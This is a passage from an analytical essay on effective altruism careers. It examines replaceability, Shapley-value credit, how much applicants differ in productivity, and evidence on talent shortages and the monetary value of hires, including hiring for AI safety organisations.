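By 2015 Todd thought that 80,000 Hours had overstated the idea. Early on, it had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was typically close to zero after subtracting what a replacement would have done. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, he wrote that some readers were mistakenly dismissing the good they could do at an excellent nonprofit, and others the harm they might do in a damaging industry, because someone else would do it anyway. MacAskill had come close to endorsing the second argument, claiming that an engineer at a petrochemical company who donates most of the salary need not leave anyone worse off, since another engineer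 would have produced the same emissions.

Todd objected that although true impact is smaller than it looks, the argument doesn't establish how much smaller. Even if it is half as large, a big benefit or a great deal of harm would still be substantial. He gave three reasons why the reduction might be modest: the employer may fail to hire anyone else at that salary, the top candidate may be much better than the next, and the displaced candidate can do good elsewhere. He added that most non-consequentialist moral theories forbid harming someone even when another person would have done it anyway.

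He apologised because the simple version might have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. He still thought that direct and true impact differ, and that replaceability favoured earning to give, but only weakly. For ordinary decisions he recommended considering career capital, the importance of the organisation's work and personal fit, or asking the employer what it would do if the candidate said no.

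This was a sensible correction. Someone choosing between two nonprofit jobs has to discount the impact of both, and if the discounts are similar, they don't change which job is better. Replaceability matters most when it differs sharply between the options, as it does between a competitive charity job and a donation nobody else would make. However, Todd's point about the top candidate is a claim about how much applicants differ, and in 2015 he offered little evidence for it beyond what employers said.

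### Several people claiming one result

Another problem with counterfactual impact is that individual people's impacts need not add up to what they achieved together. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If they fund the joint project, each can truthfully say that the world would have lost 15 units without their money. Their claims add up to 30, twice what the project achieved. If both try to maximize their own counterfactual impact, they will pass up the separate projects, which are worth 20 in total. The sum can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so neither made a counterfactual difference, even though somebody deserves credit for it.

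A careers adviser, a training fellowship and an employer may each be right that a certain researcher would not be in the field without them. Adding up their reports counts the same researcher three times.

Sempere proposes using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result. A person's Shapley value is the amount the total rises when they join, averaged over every possible order in which the participants could join. Alice adds nothing if she joins before Bob and 15 if she joins after him, so they each get 7.5. Newton and Leibniz also get half each. The Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, identical contributors get equal shares, people who never add anything get nothing, and a person's shares from separate projects can be added together.

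Applied to hiring, the rule gives most of the credit to the employer. Suppose a post is worth 100 units and seven equally good applicants would otherwise be idle. The organisation adds 100 unless it arrives before all seven applicants, which happens in one out of eight orderings. Its share is therefore 87.5, and each applicant's is about 1.8. (Sempere's published figures, 85.71 and 2.38, are for six applicants.) Ordinary counterfactual reasoning would give the organisation 100 and each applicant nothing. Sempere infers that much of a post's impact belongs to whoever created it.

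*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and treats the Shapley value as the correct way to count whenever people cooperate. But the Shapley value can mislead someone deciding alone. Suppose Bob has already committed his $1,000 to the joint project, which achieves nothing unless Alice funds it too. If she joins him, the world gains 15 units. If she funds her own project instead, it gains 10. Her Shapley value is only 7.5 in the joint project and 10 by herself, so if she maximised it, she would choose her own project and the world would gain 5 units less. When other people's plans are settled, the ordinary counterfactual is the right measure. Shapley values are more useful to a group planning together, or to a funder dividing up credit afterwards.

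They also depend on who counts as one participant. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination service. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the share drops to about 45,000.

### Whether a crowded field of applicants makes the winner replaceable

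The hiring example assumed that all seven applicants were equally good. Many job seekers assume something similar about real hiring rounds, and conclude that if hundreds of people have applied, someone else must be nearly as good as they are. But employers often report that losing their first choice would be a serious setback. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) used a spreadsheet model to see how job seekers and employers could both be sincere.

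The model draws applicants at random and compares the best with the second best. If ability follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes height, the gap between the top two narrows as more people apply and levels out near 0.3 standard deviations. If it follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far above the rest, the gap can widen instead.

Among 100 applicants, the best two score on average about 2.51 and 2.15 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose a person's output is e^(σ × score), where σ sets how much a difference in score matters. The best applicant then produces about 7% more than the second-best when σ is 0.2, and about 43% more when σ is 1.

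Let a be the top score. In a large pool the runner-up trails by roughly 1/a, so the gap in output is about σ × e^(σa) / a. More applicants mean a higher a, which raises both the exponential and the divisor, so the gap widens only when σ is greater than 1/a. With 100 applicants, a is about 2.5, so the turning point is near σ = 0.4, the value at which 80,000 Hours found that the gap stayed constant.

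The table below applies the same formula to pools of different sizes, using average scores. It sets the typical applicant's output at 100 units and shows how far the winner is ahead of the runner-up.

| σ | 10 applicants | 100 applicants | 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 units (11%) | 11 units (7%) | 11 units (6%) |
| 0.4 | 36 units (24%) | 37 units (15%) | 40 units (12%) |
| 1 | 194 units (71%) | 371 units (43%) | 639 units (33%) |

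The percentages fall in every row, including the last. When σ is 1, the gap in output between the winner and the runner-up grows with the pool, because everyone near the top is so productive. But the runner-up among 1,000 applicants still produces 75% of what the winner would, compared with 58% among 10. An employer can therefore lose a great deal when its first choice declines, even though most of the work would still get done.

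In practice the gap is smaller, partly because employers can't see ability directly. When 80,000 Hours added errors that typically multiplied an applicant's apparent productivity by between 0.4 and 2.2, the differences moved towards zero. By a rough calculation, if assessment scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, the expected difference in score between first and second choice is half as large, and a 43% lead becomes about 20%.

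Applicants also select themselves. People who would be very bad at a job or are qualified for something more senior seldom apply, so applicants are more alike than the general population. Self-selection can have the opposite effect if the strongest candidates already have good jobs and apply only when somebody persuades them to.

The number of openings matters most. One organisation that was hiring ten people at once told 80,000 Hours that it had many similar candidates and found it hard to choose between them. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only about a twentieth of the gap between the top two. Someone who narrowly gets into a large cohort, such as a training fellowship, is therefore much more replaceable than someone who wins a single post, even if the same number of people applied for both. Later hires are also more replaceable when an organisation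 hires one person at a time from a pool that isn't growing, because it takes the best people first.

### How much job performance varies

The model's results depend on σ, and the best evidence about it comes from ordinary jobs. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) reports that the standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in simple jobs, such as a mail carrier's, 32% in moderately complex ones, and 48% in highly complex ones, such as a physician's. These figures exclude sales, where the variation was considerably larger. If output is log-normal, they correspond to σ of about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.46. With σ at 0.46, the best of 100 applicants would produce about 18% more than the second best, and the gap between them in units of output would grow only slowly with the size of the pool.

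Output is far more unequal in some occupations. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd collected figures showing that the top 1% of people in moderately complex jobs, such as a cook's, produce 3.7% of total output. The top 1% of scientists with long careers account for 4% of papers and about 7% of citations, and the top 1% of companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for over 80% of the value. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, a 2025 working paper, finds that researchers differ in productivity by roughly a factor of ten. It compares them with software engineers in a 1968 study, some of whom completed coding tasks up to ten times faster than others.

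Psychologists disagree about what such figures mean. In *Cumulative Advantage* (2016), Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues analysed 229 datasets covering about 625,000 people. They found that extreme inequality in output was more likely in complex jobs with a lot of autonomy and less likely where something limited how much a person could produce. Two members of that team had reported extreme results in earlier work, but Beck, Beatty and Sackett had argued in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that those results might come from the measures used. Beck and colleagues wanted measures of what people do, whereas Aguinis and O'Boyle's side counted results.

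The sceptics' distinction matters for replaceability because success brings further chances to succeed. Aguinis and colleagues give the example of an American football receiver whose teammates throw him more passes after a good season, so he scores more without getting any better. A replacement who had received those passes would have scored some of the same points. Differences in results therefore overstate what an employer loses when its first choice turns down the job.

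Luck also inflates the differences, and an employer can only choose on what it can predict. Daniel and Todd examined a model of physicists' careers by Sinatra and colleagues, in which a paper's citations are the product of a stable ability factor and luck. Luck dominates for a single paper but averages out over a career. The top 1% of scientists hold 7.2% of all citations but only 3.1% of the total ability factor, and a scientist at the 99th percentile has 2.9 times the median ability. That implies a σ of about 0.46 for expected citations per paper, almost the same as for highly complex jobs in general. The spread over whole careers is wider because scientists also differ in how many papers they write.

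Employers can estimate the ability factor from a long publication record, but few people applying for a first research job have one. Some evidence suggests that it can be estimated earlier, since each additional point scored at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, is associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations later.

Todd summarised this work in 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021). He concluded that predictable differences are probably large in some important fields, though smaller than past results suggest, and that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could raise a person's expected output several times over. The citation figures in the fuller review don't support a jump that large. A scientist at the 80th percentile has 2.1 times the median number of citations, and one at the 90th has 3.1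 times the median, or about 50% more.

During the review, Todd and Daniel became slightly less confident that very large predictable differences are widespread, but they still thought it reasonable to expect them where work is complex and has no natural ceiling. Research, founding an organisation and public writing fit that description better than most operations jobs. None of these datasets covers applicants to existential-risk organisations, so the size of σ there is a guess. The most direct evidence is employers' own estimates of what they would lose if their first choice turned them down.

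## What counts as a talent shortage, and how it is measured

People use "talent shortage" to describe several different situations, and one more applicant would help in only some of them. Employers who would lose a lot if their first choice declined often say that their field is short of talent, and they can be right even when job seekers with dozens of rejections are also right to doubt it.

### Money, people and other limits

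An organisation has a talent constraint when a lack of suitable people limits what it can do, and a funding constraint when a lack of money does. A bottleneck is the input whose increase would raise output most, and it may be neither people nor money. 80,000 Hours listed eight kinds of bottleneck in 2018, including new ideas, political capital and coordination. Absorptive capacity is how many new people or dollars a field can put to good use in a given period.

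A charity whose simple programme needs rare, expensive specialists may lack both money and people. Several organisations told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that they lacked neither. Such a group may be waiting for a better plan, or its managers may have no time to take on anyone new.

80,000 Hours also used a narrower definition, under which an organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could take a fairly important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. This definition helps people choose between the two, but it gives odd results when candidates earn little. An administrator who could donate only $3,000 a year will usually contribute more as an employee, whether or not administrators are scarce. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed instead that an organisation is talent-constrained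 if it can't easily hire the people it needs despite offering competitive pay.

Absorptive capacity is easier to measure for money than for people. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed leaders at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, an effective altruism meeting. It asked how much their organisation could take from a new funder willing to give until an extra dollar did less than half as much good as it does now. Answers from 11 organisations totalled $86.25 million for one year, with a median of $5 million. A job seeker would learn more from asking how many people an organisation could add before the next one was half as useful.

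### Why pay doesn't rise to close the gap

In the 1950s, American employers complained of a shortage of engineers and scientists. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, asked in what sense such a shortage could exist. In the textbook account, employers who can't fill their posts at the going wage offer more, which attracts workers and leads some employers to hire fewer people, until the shortage disappears. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained that a shortage could still last for years if demand kept growing, because pay would always be catching up.

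Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked occupations. For a single occupation it is short. Let X be the shortage, meaning the number of workers employers want at current pay minus the number available at that pay. Pay, p, rises in proportion to the shortage, so dp/dt = kX, where k is how fast employers react. Demand grows by e posts a year, and each unit increase in pay narrows the gap by m posts. Then

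dX/dt = e − mkX

and the shortage settles at X = e/(mk).

Suppose demand grows by 12 posts a year, each extra $1,000 of salary narrows the gap between demand and supply by two posts, and employers raise salaries by $500 a year for every unfilled post. The shortage settles at 12/(2 × 0.5) = 12 posts, while salaries rise by $6,000 a year. If employers raise salaries by only $250 a year for every unfilled post, the shortage settles at 24 posts, but salaries still rise by $6,000 a year. Pay also rises in linked occupations where demand hasn't grown, because people leave them for the better-paid work.

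A lasting shortage of this kind should therefore come with steadily rising pay. When a nonprofit complains that nobody suitable applies, the reason may instead be that its salary is well below what suitable people earn elsewhere, and few of them will accept less.

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports leaders' views on spending more to attract staff. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% would win over about one more candidate in ten and increase total costs by about 30%, since existing staff would want raises too. Others mentioned institutional limits on pay, resentment among colleagues and how higher pay would look to donors. One said that qualified people "just don't really exist", and another that the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic, so higher pay would do little to attract them. But some would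 have raised salaries, and one thought the difficulty was learning to trust and train people who could eventually do the work.

Raising salaries to attract a new hire also means paying existing staff more. If ten people earn $50,000 each and an employer raises salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh, the new hire costs $55,000 plus $5,000 for each colleague, or $105,000 in total. This is a good reason for caution unless the employer values the hire at several times that sum, as many leaders said they did.

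The claim about altruism is weaker. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* argues that willingness to accept low pay is a poor guide to how well someone would do the job. Low pay also deters experienced people most, because they have better-paid alternatives, are more likely to have children and mortgages, and probably care less about the status of working for the movement. This would explain why employers struggle to find experienced managers and policy experts while recent graduates compete for junior jobs. However, the post had little pay data to support this, and mainly proposed collecting some.

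In *Talent gaps from the perspective of a talent limited organization* (2017), a charity reported trying salaries between $10,000 and $50,000 without attracting better applicants. After a commenter couldn't recall any advertisement with a salary near $50,000, the charity confirmed that it had never posted one. Instead, it had asked candidates late in the interviews what they wanted to earn. Anyone put off by the expected salary would have been gone by then, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether higher pay attracts better applicants.

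### Ten supervisors and forty juniors

Employers can also be short of supervisors, which higher pay wouldn't fix quickly. Suppose a field has ten supervisors, each able to guide four juniors, and 200 capable juniors want to join. The field takes 40 and turns away 160. A 41st junior would add almost nothing, because nobody would have time to guide them, but an eleventh supervisor would make room for four more. With S supervisors and J willing juniors, the number of juniors doing useful work is the smaller of J and 4S.

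Employers in this field report a severe shortage, while capable applicants report that nobody will hire them. Both are right because the field is short of people to supervise junior staff. Paying juniors more would only attract more applicants for the same jobs. Paying supervisors more might attract some from outside the field, but if few outsiders can do the job, it would mostly move existing supervisors between employers.

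Even the quickest remedy, promoting juniors to supervisors, may be slow. If one junior in 20 becomes a supervisor each year, the field gains two supervisors and eight junior places in the first year. At that growth rate of 20% a year, it would take almost nine years to make room for all 200, even if nobody left and nobody else joined the queue. The shortage lasts longer if supervisors take on fewer juniors to do more of their own research.

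The AI safety field looks much like this. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship training AI safety researchers under experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that a lack of senior researchers able to supervise others was making organisations extremely selective and keeping promising people out. *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating*, a post based on careers workshops, describes how a shortage of managers also raises the standard for everyone else, because organisations then look for people who can solve problems without much guidance.

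80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…* (2018) gives further reasons why an employer that prizes its staff may hire slowly. A group of under 30 people can train and get to know only a few newcomers a year. A bad hire can undo the work of several good ones, and running a hiring round takes senior people's time. Leaders who put a high value on a recent hire are also thinking of someone they have already found, trained and come to trust, all of which they would still have to do with the next hire.

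A commenter on the same post said that organisations would take nearly everyone who met a very high standard for senior jobs, and that these people need little managing. The commenter added that there would never be enough junior jobs for all the talented applicants.

### What rejection rates show

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that runs conferences and supports local groups, published unusually detailed figures on its hiring between January 2021 and April 2022. Its seven main vacancies drew an average of 54 applications each. About 48% of applicants reached the first stage of assessment, and CEA reported hiring 2.4% of all applicants. It advised caution because some applications, such as those that were incomplete or showed no familiarity with effective altruism, had no chance of success.

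A reader objected that the 2.4% rate left out a main vacancy that CEA had failed to fill, and CEA agreed that including it would be more useful. The reader also wanted to count five "expressions of interest", which invited applications for jobs that CEA wasn't actively trying to fill. Each drew almost as many applications as a main vacancy, and none led to a hire. CEA replied that the expressions of interest had a higher bar and served partly as a waiting list for later rounds.

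| Vacancies counted | Hires | Applications | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six main vacancies that CEA filled | 7 | about 290 | 2.4% |
| All seven main vacancies | 7 | about 376 | 1.9% |
| Main vacancies and expressions of interest | 7 | about 640 | 1.1% |

These rates don't measure a person's chance of finding work, because people can apply for more than one job. As another commenter pointed out, if the same 50 people all apply for five jobs, each at a different employer, each employer hires 2% of its applicants but 10% of the people get a job.

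The two sides also disagreed about whether CEA was unusually selective. It hired one of 52 applicants (about 2%) for a product manager job, while technology companies using the recruitment platform Ashby made offers to about 8% of applicants and hired about 4%. CEA at first described the odds as similar, then deleted the sentence. It argued that it could hardly have been more demanding than those companies, because none of its finalists had ever held the title of product manager. CEA advertised a later round for the same kind of job on more job boards and received 113 applications, though its standards had barely changed.

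CEA's critic had the rejection rates right, but as CEA said, they are weak evidence of the standard it applied. Everyone offered one of the main jobs accepted, so pay wasn't driving finalists away. But CEA also said promising people it approached often declined to apply, and rejection rates don't include them.

Ball (2025), in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, described the same market from an applicant's perspective. Ball had applied for about 25 jobs since January. Most had attracted 300 to 400 applicants, and one, at Open Philanthropy, more than 1,200. Ball asked why organisations ran long, expensive hiring rounds when they already knew of so many capable people, and warned that rejected applicants might come to feel misled rather than outcompeted.

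An 80,000 Hours employee replied that five hiring rounds there had each drawn 91 to 137 applicants. Another commenter guessed that at least two-thirds of the 1,200 applications were worthless, since software now fills in the forms. A third, with hiring experience, could think of dozens or hundreds of people to employ as researchers, but had much more trouble finding people who could set a research strategy and carry it out without help. This commenter accepted Ball's evidence but still described a shortage, as in the supervisor example.

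The argument resumed in February 2026, when *80,000 Hours says we need more people* asked why well-funded organisations working on urgent problems created so few jobs. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, said that applicants with excellent credentials often lacked the particular skills or background knowledge of AI safety that employers wanted, and that organisations lacked the management capacity to take on more people.

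The author replied that technology companies had expanded quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic by hiring people who weren't a perfect fit and training them, and asked why funders weren't spending more on managers and training if management was the obstacle. Barnes's explanation is consistent with the MATS interviews, but it doesn't explain the funders' choice. Rapid hiring is riskier for a group of 15 than for a large company, but that is a reason to build up management before hiring quickly.

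Another commenter, who had talked with people in mid-career, thought employers gave too much weight to experience within effective altruism. Someone with two years in the movement could be hired over a manager who had held far more responsibility elsewhere, even though employers said they wanted managers. If so, employers are causing part of the shortage. Nobody in the exchange had data on how often this happens, but comparing rejected managers' records with those of the people hired would be an easy way to check.

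The same mismatch exists in the wider job market. *'It feels challenging to break through'* (Munis, 2026) reports that two-thirds of recruiters said it had become harder to find qualified people even as applications increased. Rejecting many applicants while a post stays unfilled is therefore not evidence of a problem specific to existential-risk work.

### Asking leaders what they need

Many claims about which skills are scarce come from surveys of leaders. The series began with 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), which covered 16 organisations in August 2016. The best-documented survey is 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). It had 37 respondents, about two-thirds of those approached, mostly from 20 named organisations. The average question had 25 answers. Organisations rated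 their talent constraint at 2.8 out of 4 and their funding constraint at 1.5.

Respondents could pick up to six kinds of talent that their own organisation would need more of over the next five years, and up to six that effective altruism as a whole would need. The table shows how many people chose some of the 23 options.

| Kind of talent | Own organisation | Effective altruism as a whole |
|---|---|---|
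| Operations | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 20 | 17 |
| Generalist researchers | 19 | 14 |
| Machine learning and AI expertise | 11 | 19 |
| Founders and entrepreneurs | 9 | 14 |
| Government and policy experts | 7 | 23 |
| Software development | 4 | 2 |
| Philosophers | 2 | 0 |

The first column is better evidence because leaders know their own vacancies. The second column gives their opinions on strategy for the whole movement, which may have been right. Government and policy experts came top in that column, although only seven leaders wanted them for their own organisations. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether the leaders wanted these experts to join governments, work on policy elsewhere or found new organisations.

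Asking what people need "more of" also mixes how useful a skill is with how hard it is to find. 80,000 Hours suspected that philosophers came last because the movement already had so many. A low score could equally mean that a skill is rare but not very useful.

80,000 Hours said it was more confident in the 2017 survey because the 2018 results were similar. But 16 of the 17 organisations named in 2017 appeared again in 2018, so it had largely asked the same group twice. Three of the 37 respondents worked at 80,000 Hours. It had also published an article calling operations management one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks, so some leaders may have been repeating its advice.

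Some rankings changed from year to year. Operations rose from the middle of the list in 2017 to the top in 2018, while web developers went from significant demand in 2016 to near the bottom in 2017. Leaders were supposed to look five years ahead, but swings this large suggest that many were thinking of the jobs they were trying to fill at the time. Many also answered quickly, and in 2017 several inverted one difficult ratio.

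The 2024 survey by Rethink Priorities gave 25 respondents 30 minutes to complete it. They rated, from 1 to 7, how valuable it would be to recruit for each skill over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8, and philosophical training averaged 3.0. Respondents agreed fairly closely about leadership, government and policy expertise, and operations, but disagreed considerably about most other skills.

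These ratings measure value even more than the 2018 choices did, since respondents could give every skill a high score. When respondents rated personal traits such as honesty and grit, every trait scored above the midpoint. The organisers had also chosen the forum's attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions, which may help explain why media experience scored well. A shorter version of the survey sent to other organisations drew only seven responses.

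Generalist research ranked third in 2018 but was among the lowest-rated skills in 2024, according to a reply to Ball. This may be because more researchers had entered the field, but the question and the respondents had also changed. Management and leadership were rated highly in both years, so demand for them is the most reliable finding in the series.

### Asking people who hire

Surveys limited to one field avoid averaging AI safety's hiring needs with those of animal welfare and global health. In 2025, Barnes and Todd heard from 38 people running AI safety organisations for 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*. The hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff (senior generalists who keep an organisation running for its head), people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI safety.

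This comes closer to measuring scarcity, because the question was about difficulty, not value. It is also specific enough to act on. But the published summary is a newsletter that gives no response rate or count of how many people named each profile, so two respondents or 20 might have mentioned Mandarin. It said that one to three years of relevant experience was often enough outside technical research, and directed readers to more than 300 vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board.

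BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, reports more demanding requirements in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. Hiring managers most wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks. BlueDot's composite profile of a research lead, for example, describes a recognised expert with publications and a strong professional network. These employers had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the salaries of big technology companies. Their complaint doesn't meet the test in *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, because they were looking for people willing to take less than they could earn elsewhere.

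BlueDot ended by recommending its own free 30-hour course, which it called a strong signal of motivation to employers, so it has an interest in concluding that capable people mainly lack background knowledge. The finding about independent workers is more credible, partly because MATS reported something similar and partly because a short course can't provide what these employers said they wanted most.

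### Counting job advertisements

Job advertisements record employers' actions rather than their survey answers. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations. The board tags each posting with one or more of the main skills it requires.

| Skill | Share of postings |
|---|---|
| Research | 43% |
| Policy | 24% |
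| Software engineering | 21% |
| Operations | 19% |
| Information security | 19% |
| Management | 14% |
| Outreach | 7% |
| Legal | 1% |
| Finance | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many jobs need several skills. Almost half of the policy postings and almost half of the software engineering postings also required research. The operations figure is probably too high, because until mid-2024 the board put strategy jobs under the same tag. A rough correction lowers it to about 15%.

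These figures show which skills employers ask for, but not which are scarce. Suppose there are 40 research vacancies with 30 qualified applicants each, and ten operations vacancies with one each. Employers want four times as many researchers, but one more research applicant changes little, while an operations job would go unfilled without its only qualified applicant. The real market may be similar. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an event announcement that cites two recent analyses, says that research postings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other postings often attract only a few.

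A count of postings can be an inaccurate measure even of demand. One posting may be for several hires, and an employer may advertise the same job twice. Organisations fill many jobs without advertising them, probably including a large share of senior ones. The board's staff also choose which jobs to list.

A few large employers can also skew the figures. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, together posted 468 of the jobs, or about one in eight. Software engineering appeared in 24% of postings from public institutions, but only 12% when the institute was excluded.

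How often employers have to repost a job is a better sign of scarcity. In a reply to Ball, a staff member at Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work improving the lives of animals, gave figures for 3,000 jobs the organization had published from 2021 to 2024. Employers had reposted 18% of about 380 "high-impact" jobs, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Part of this difference is circular, because the definition of "high-impact" included jobs requiring skills already thought to be scarce. The figures also come from another field. Existential-risk employers could publish the same statistic, along with how long each job took to fill and how many applicants they would have been happy to hire.

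*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview, finds that the evidence so far varies greatly between kinds of role and leaves many questions open. Much of that evidence also comes from 80,000 Hours, which ran the leader surveys from 2016 to 2018, collaborated on the one in 2024, surveyed AI safety employers in 2025 and chooses the jobs on the board. CEA also collaborated on the 2024 survey and supplied the fullest hiring data, while MATS and BlueDot train people for the jobs they asked about. As with the career rankings, this overlap makes the sources' agreement weaker evidence. The reported shortage of experienced managers is still believable, because it also explains why so many good junior applicants fail.

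## What a hire or a career change is worth in money

Advisers and funders try to put a dollar figure on a person's work, because a ranking of scarce skills doesn't show how much a funder should spend on finding people who have them. Someone with a job offer can use the figure to compare taking the job with earning to give, and a funder can use it to compare a training programme with a research grant. The figure is usually the extra donations that an employer would accept in exchange for losing the person. It can be many times the person's salary, which only has to be high enough for them to take the job.

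80,000 Hours first collected these figures in 2016, when it asked twelve organisations how large a donation would have exactly made up for not making their last hire. The mean answer was $505,000 and the median $307,000. 80,000 Hours inferred that someone with similar skills should earn to give instead if they could donate more than $500,000 over the few years they would spend in such a job. It later noticed that the question didn't specify whether the donation was one-off or yearly. If respondents had a yearly donation in mind, the threshold over a typical four-year stay would be about $2 million.

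### What leaders would accept for losing a hire

In its 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours asked leaders a clearer question: if a typical recent hire became unable to work for anyone for three years, "how much financial compensation would you need to receive today" to be indifferent to the loss? Senior hires included directors of operations and research, and junior hires included research assistants and events organisers.

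| Hire and year | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, 2017 | $500,000 | $1 million | $8.2 million | $19 million |
| Senior, 2018 | $380,000 | $3 million | $7.4 million | $20 million |
| Junior, 2017 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1.3 million | $1 million |
| Junior, 2018 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $1.05 million | $3.2 million |

A few very high answers pull the means far above the medians. In 2018, nine of the 27 respondents wanted $10 million or more for a senior hire. The 2017 mean for junior hires is higher than the 90th percentile, so one or two of the 23 respondents must account for most of it. The senior median tripled in a year, but this is probably noise, because 80,000 Hours had mostly surveyed the same organisations and their senior staff are unlikely to have become three times as valuable.

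80,000 Hours also asked how much Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) should pay to add someone to the community who could enter a particular career path. Eighteen people answered.

| The person could get a job in | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research at a leading organisation | $2.5 million | $3.3 million |
| AI policy, as a senior US government security official | $2.5 million | $11.8 million |
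| AI strategy research at a leading organisation | $1.43 million | $4.0 million |
| China-related work, after a master's degree there | $1 million | $2.1 million |
| Biosecurity policy at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $950,000 | $1.6 million |

These medians are all lower than the $3 million for keeping a senior hire for three years, although they cover the rest of a career. Part of the reason may be that some of the jobs are less senior. The questions also differed, because leaders valued their own hires in extra donations to their own organisations, and the paths in money that Open Philanthropy could have spent elsewhere. Some leaders may have assumed Open Philanthropy would cut that year's grants, and others that it would cut its least valuable future spending, such as global health grants thirty years later. The value of a dollar therefore varies in these surveys, which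 makes the path figures a poor basis for choosing between paths.

### Four explanations for the high figures

The answers puzzled readers because organisations that valued staff so highly were hiring slowly. In 2019, 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* defined a hire's theoretical value as the extra impact the organisation has because of them, minus their salary, the managers' time they take up and any other costs. If the organisation would otherwise have hired someone else, that person's value must also be subtracted.

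Very high values are possible. GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee. Someone who made its recommendations 2% better would add $2 million a year. But 80,000 Hours thought mistakes had probably inflated respondents' answers. Most had apparently thought for only a couple of minutes. They could easily picture losing a colleague, but not how they would adapt or what they would do with the money, and they may have forgotten that the loss would free some of a manager's time. Pride in their own organisations could also have raised the figures. Other mistakes would lower them, such as overlooking that a junior employee might later become a manager.

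Another explanation is that hires for the same job differ greatly in value. 80,000 Hours illustrated this with three candidates who would each take up a tenth of a manager's time, valued at $100,000 a year.

| Candidate | Yearly output | Less management time | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

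A produces only 36% more than B but adds five times as much value. The example explains why an employer might leave a post empty when C is the only applicant, but it is less useful for explaining answers in the millions, because subtracting the same cost from everyone doesn't change the gap between them. An organisation that gets B instead of A loses $40,000 a year whether management time costs $100,000 or nothing. The gap widens if A needs less managing. If A took up only $20,000 of a manager's time, A would add $130,000 and B would still add $10,000.

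The third explanation is that an organisation that can raise funds whenever it wants to expand has little use for another donation, so it would turn down a huge one to keep an employee. If an extra dollar does a tenth as much good there as at a poorer organisation, a hire it wouldn't give up for $3 million does only as much good as $300,000 donated to the poorer one. Someone choosing between the job and earning to give should use the $300,000 figure, because a donor can give to whichever organisation needs the money most.

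Finally, the figures include the cost of finding a replacement. If a hiring round took a month of senior staff time worth $100,000, it would add $100,000 to the figure. Testing candidates can take longer than a month. When Open Philanthropy recruited research analysts in 2018, it usually couldn't tell who would be a good fit until about two months into an in-person trial. The replacement cost is a reason for current staff to stay, but it has no bearing on whether anyone else should apply.

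80,000 Hours didn't know how much each explanation contributed, and advised against relying on the numbers for career decisions. In notes to its 2018 annual review, it said it should have been more sceptical of the numbers and had thought too little about how much senior staff time new recruits take up. It also drafted a better question, in which a genie lets the respondent choose between an applicant who is better than the next best by as much as the last hire seemed to be, and a sum of money for any organisations the respondent names. The new wording would keep easy fundraising and the cost of replacing someone from distorting the answers, but respondents could still guess badly.

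### First choice, second choice or nobody

In the 2024 survey, Rethink Priorities separated some of these effects. It asked leaders to imagine a typical hiring round and say how much compensation they would need to accept their second choice instead of their first, and how much they would need to leave the post empty. It then asked how much money the whole effective altruism community would need in place of one more person with the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire.

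| Mean answer | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| A filled post instead of an empty one | $272,222 | $1.45 million |
| One more such person in the community | $2.04 million | $7.31 million |

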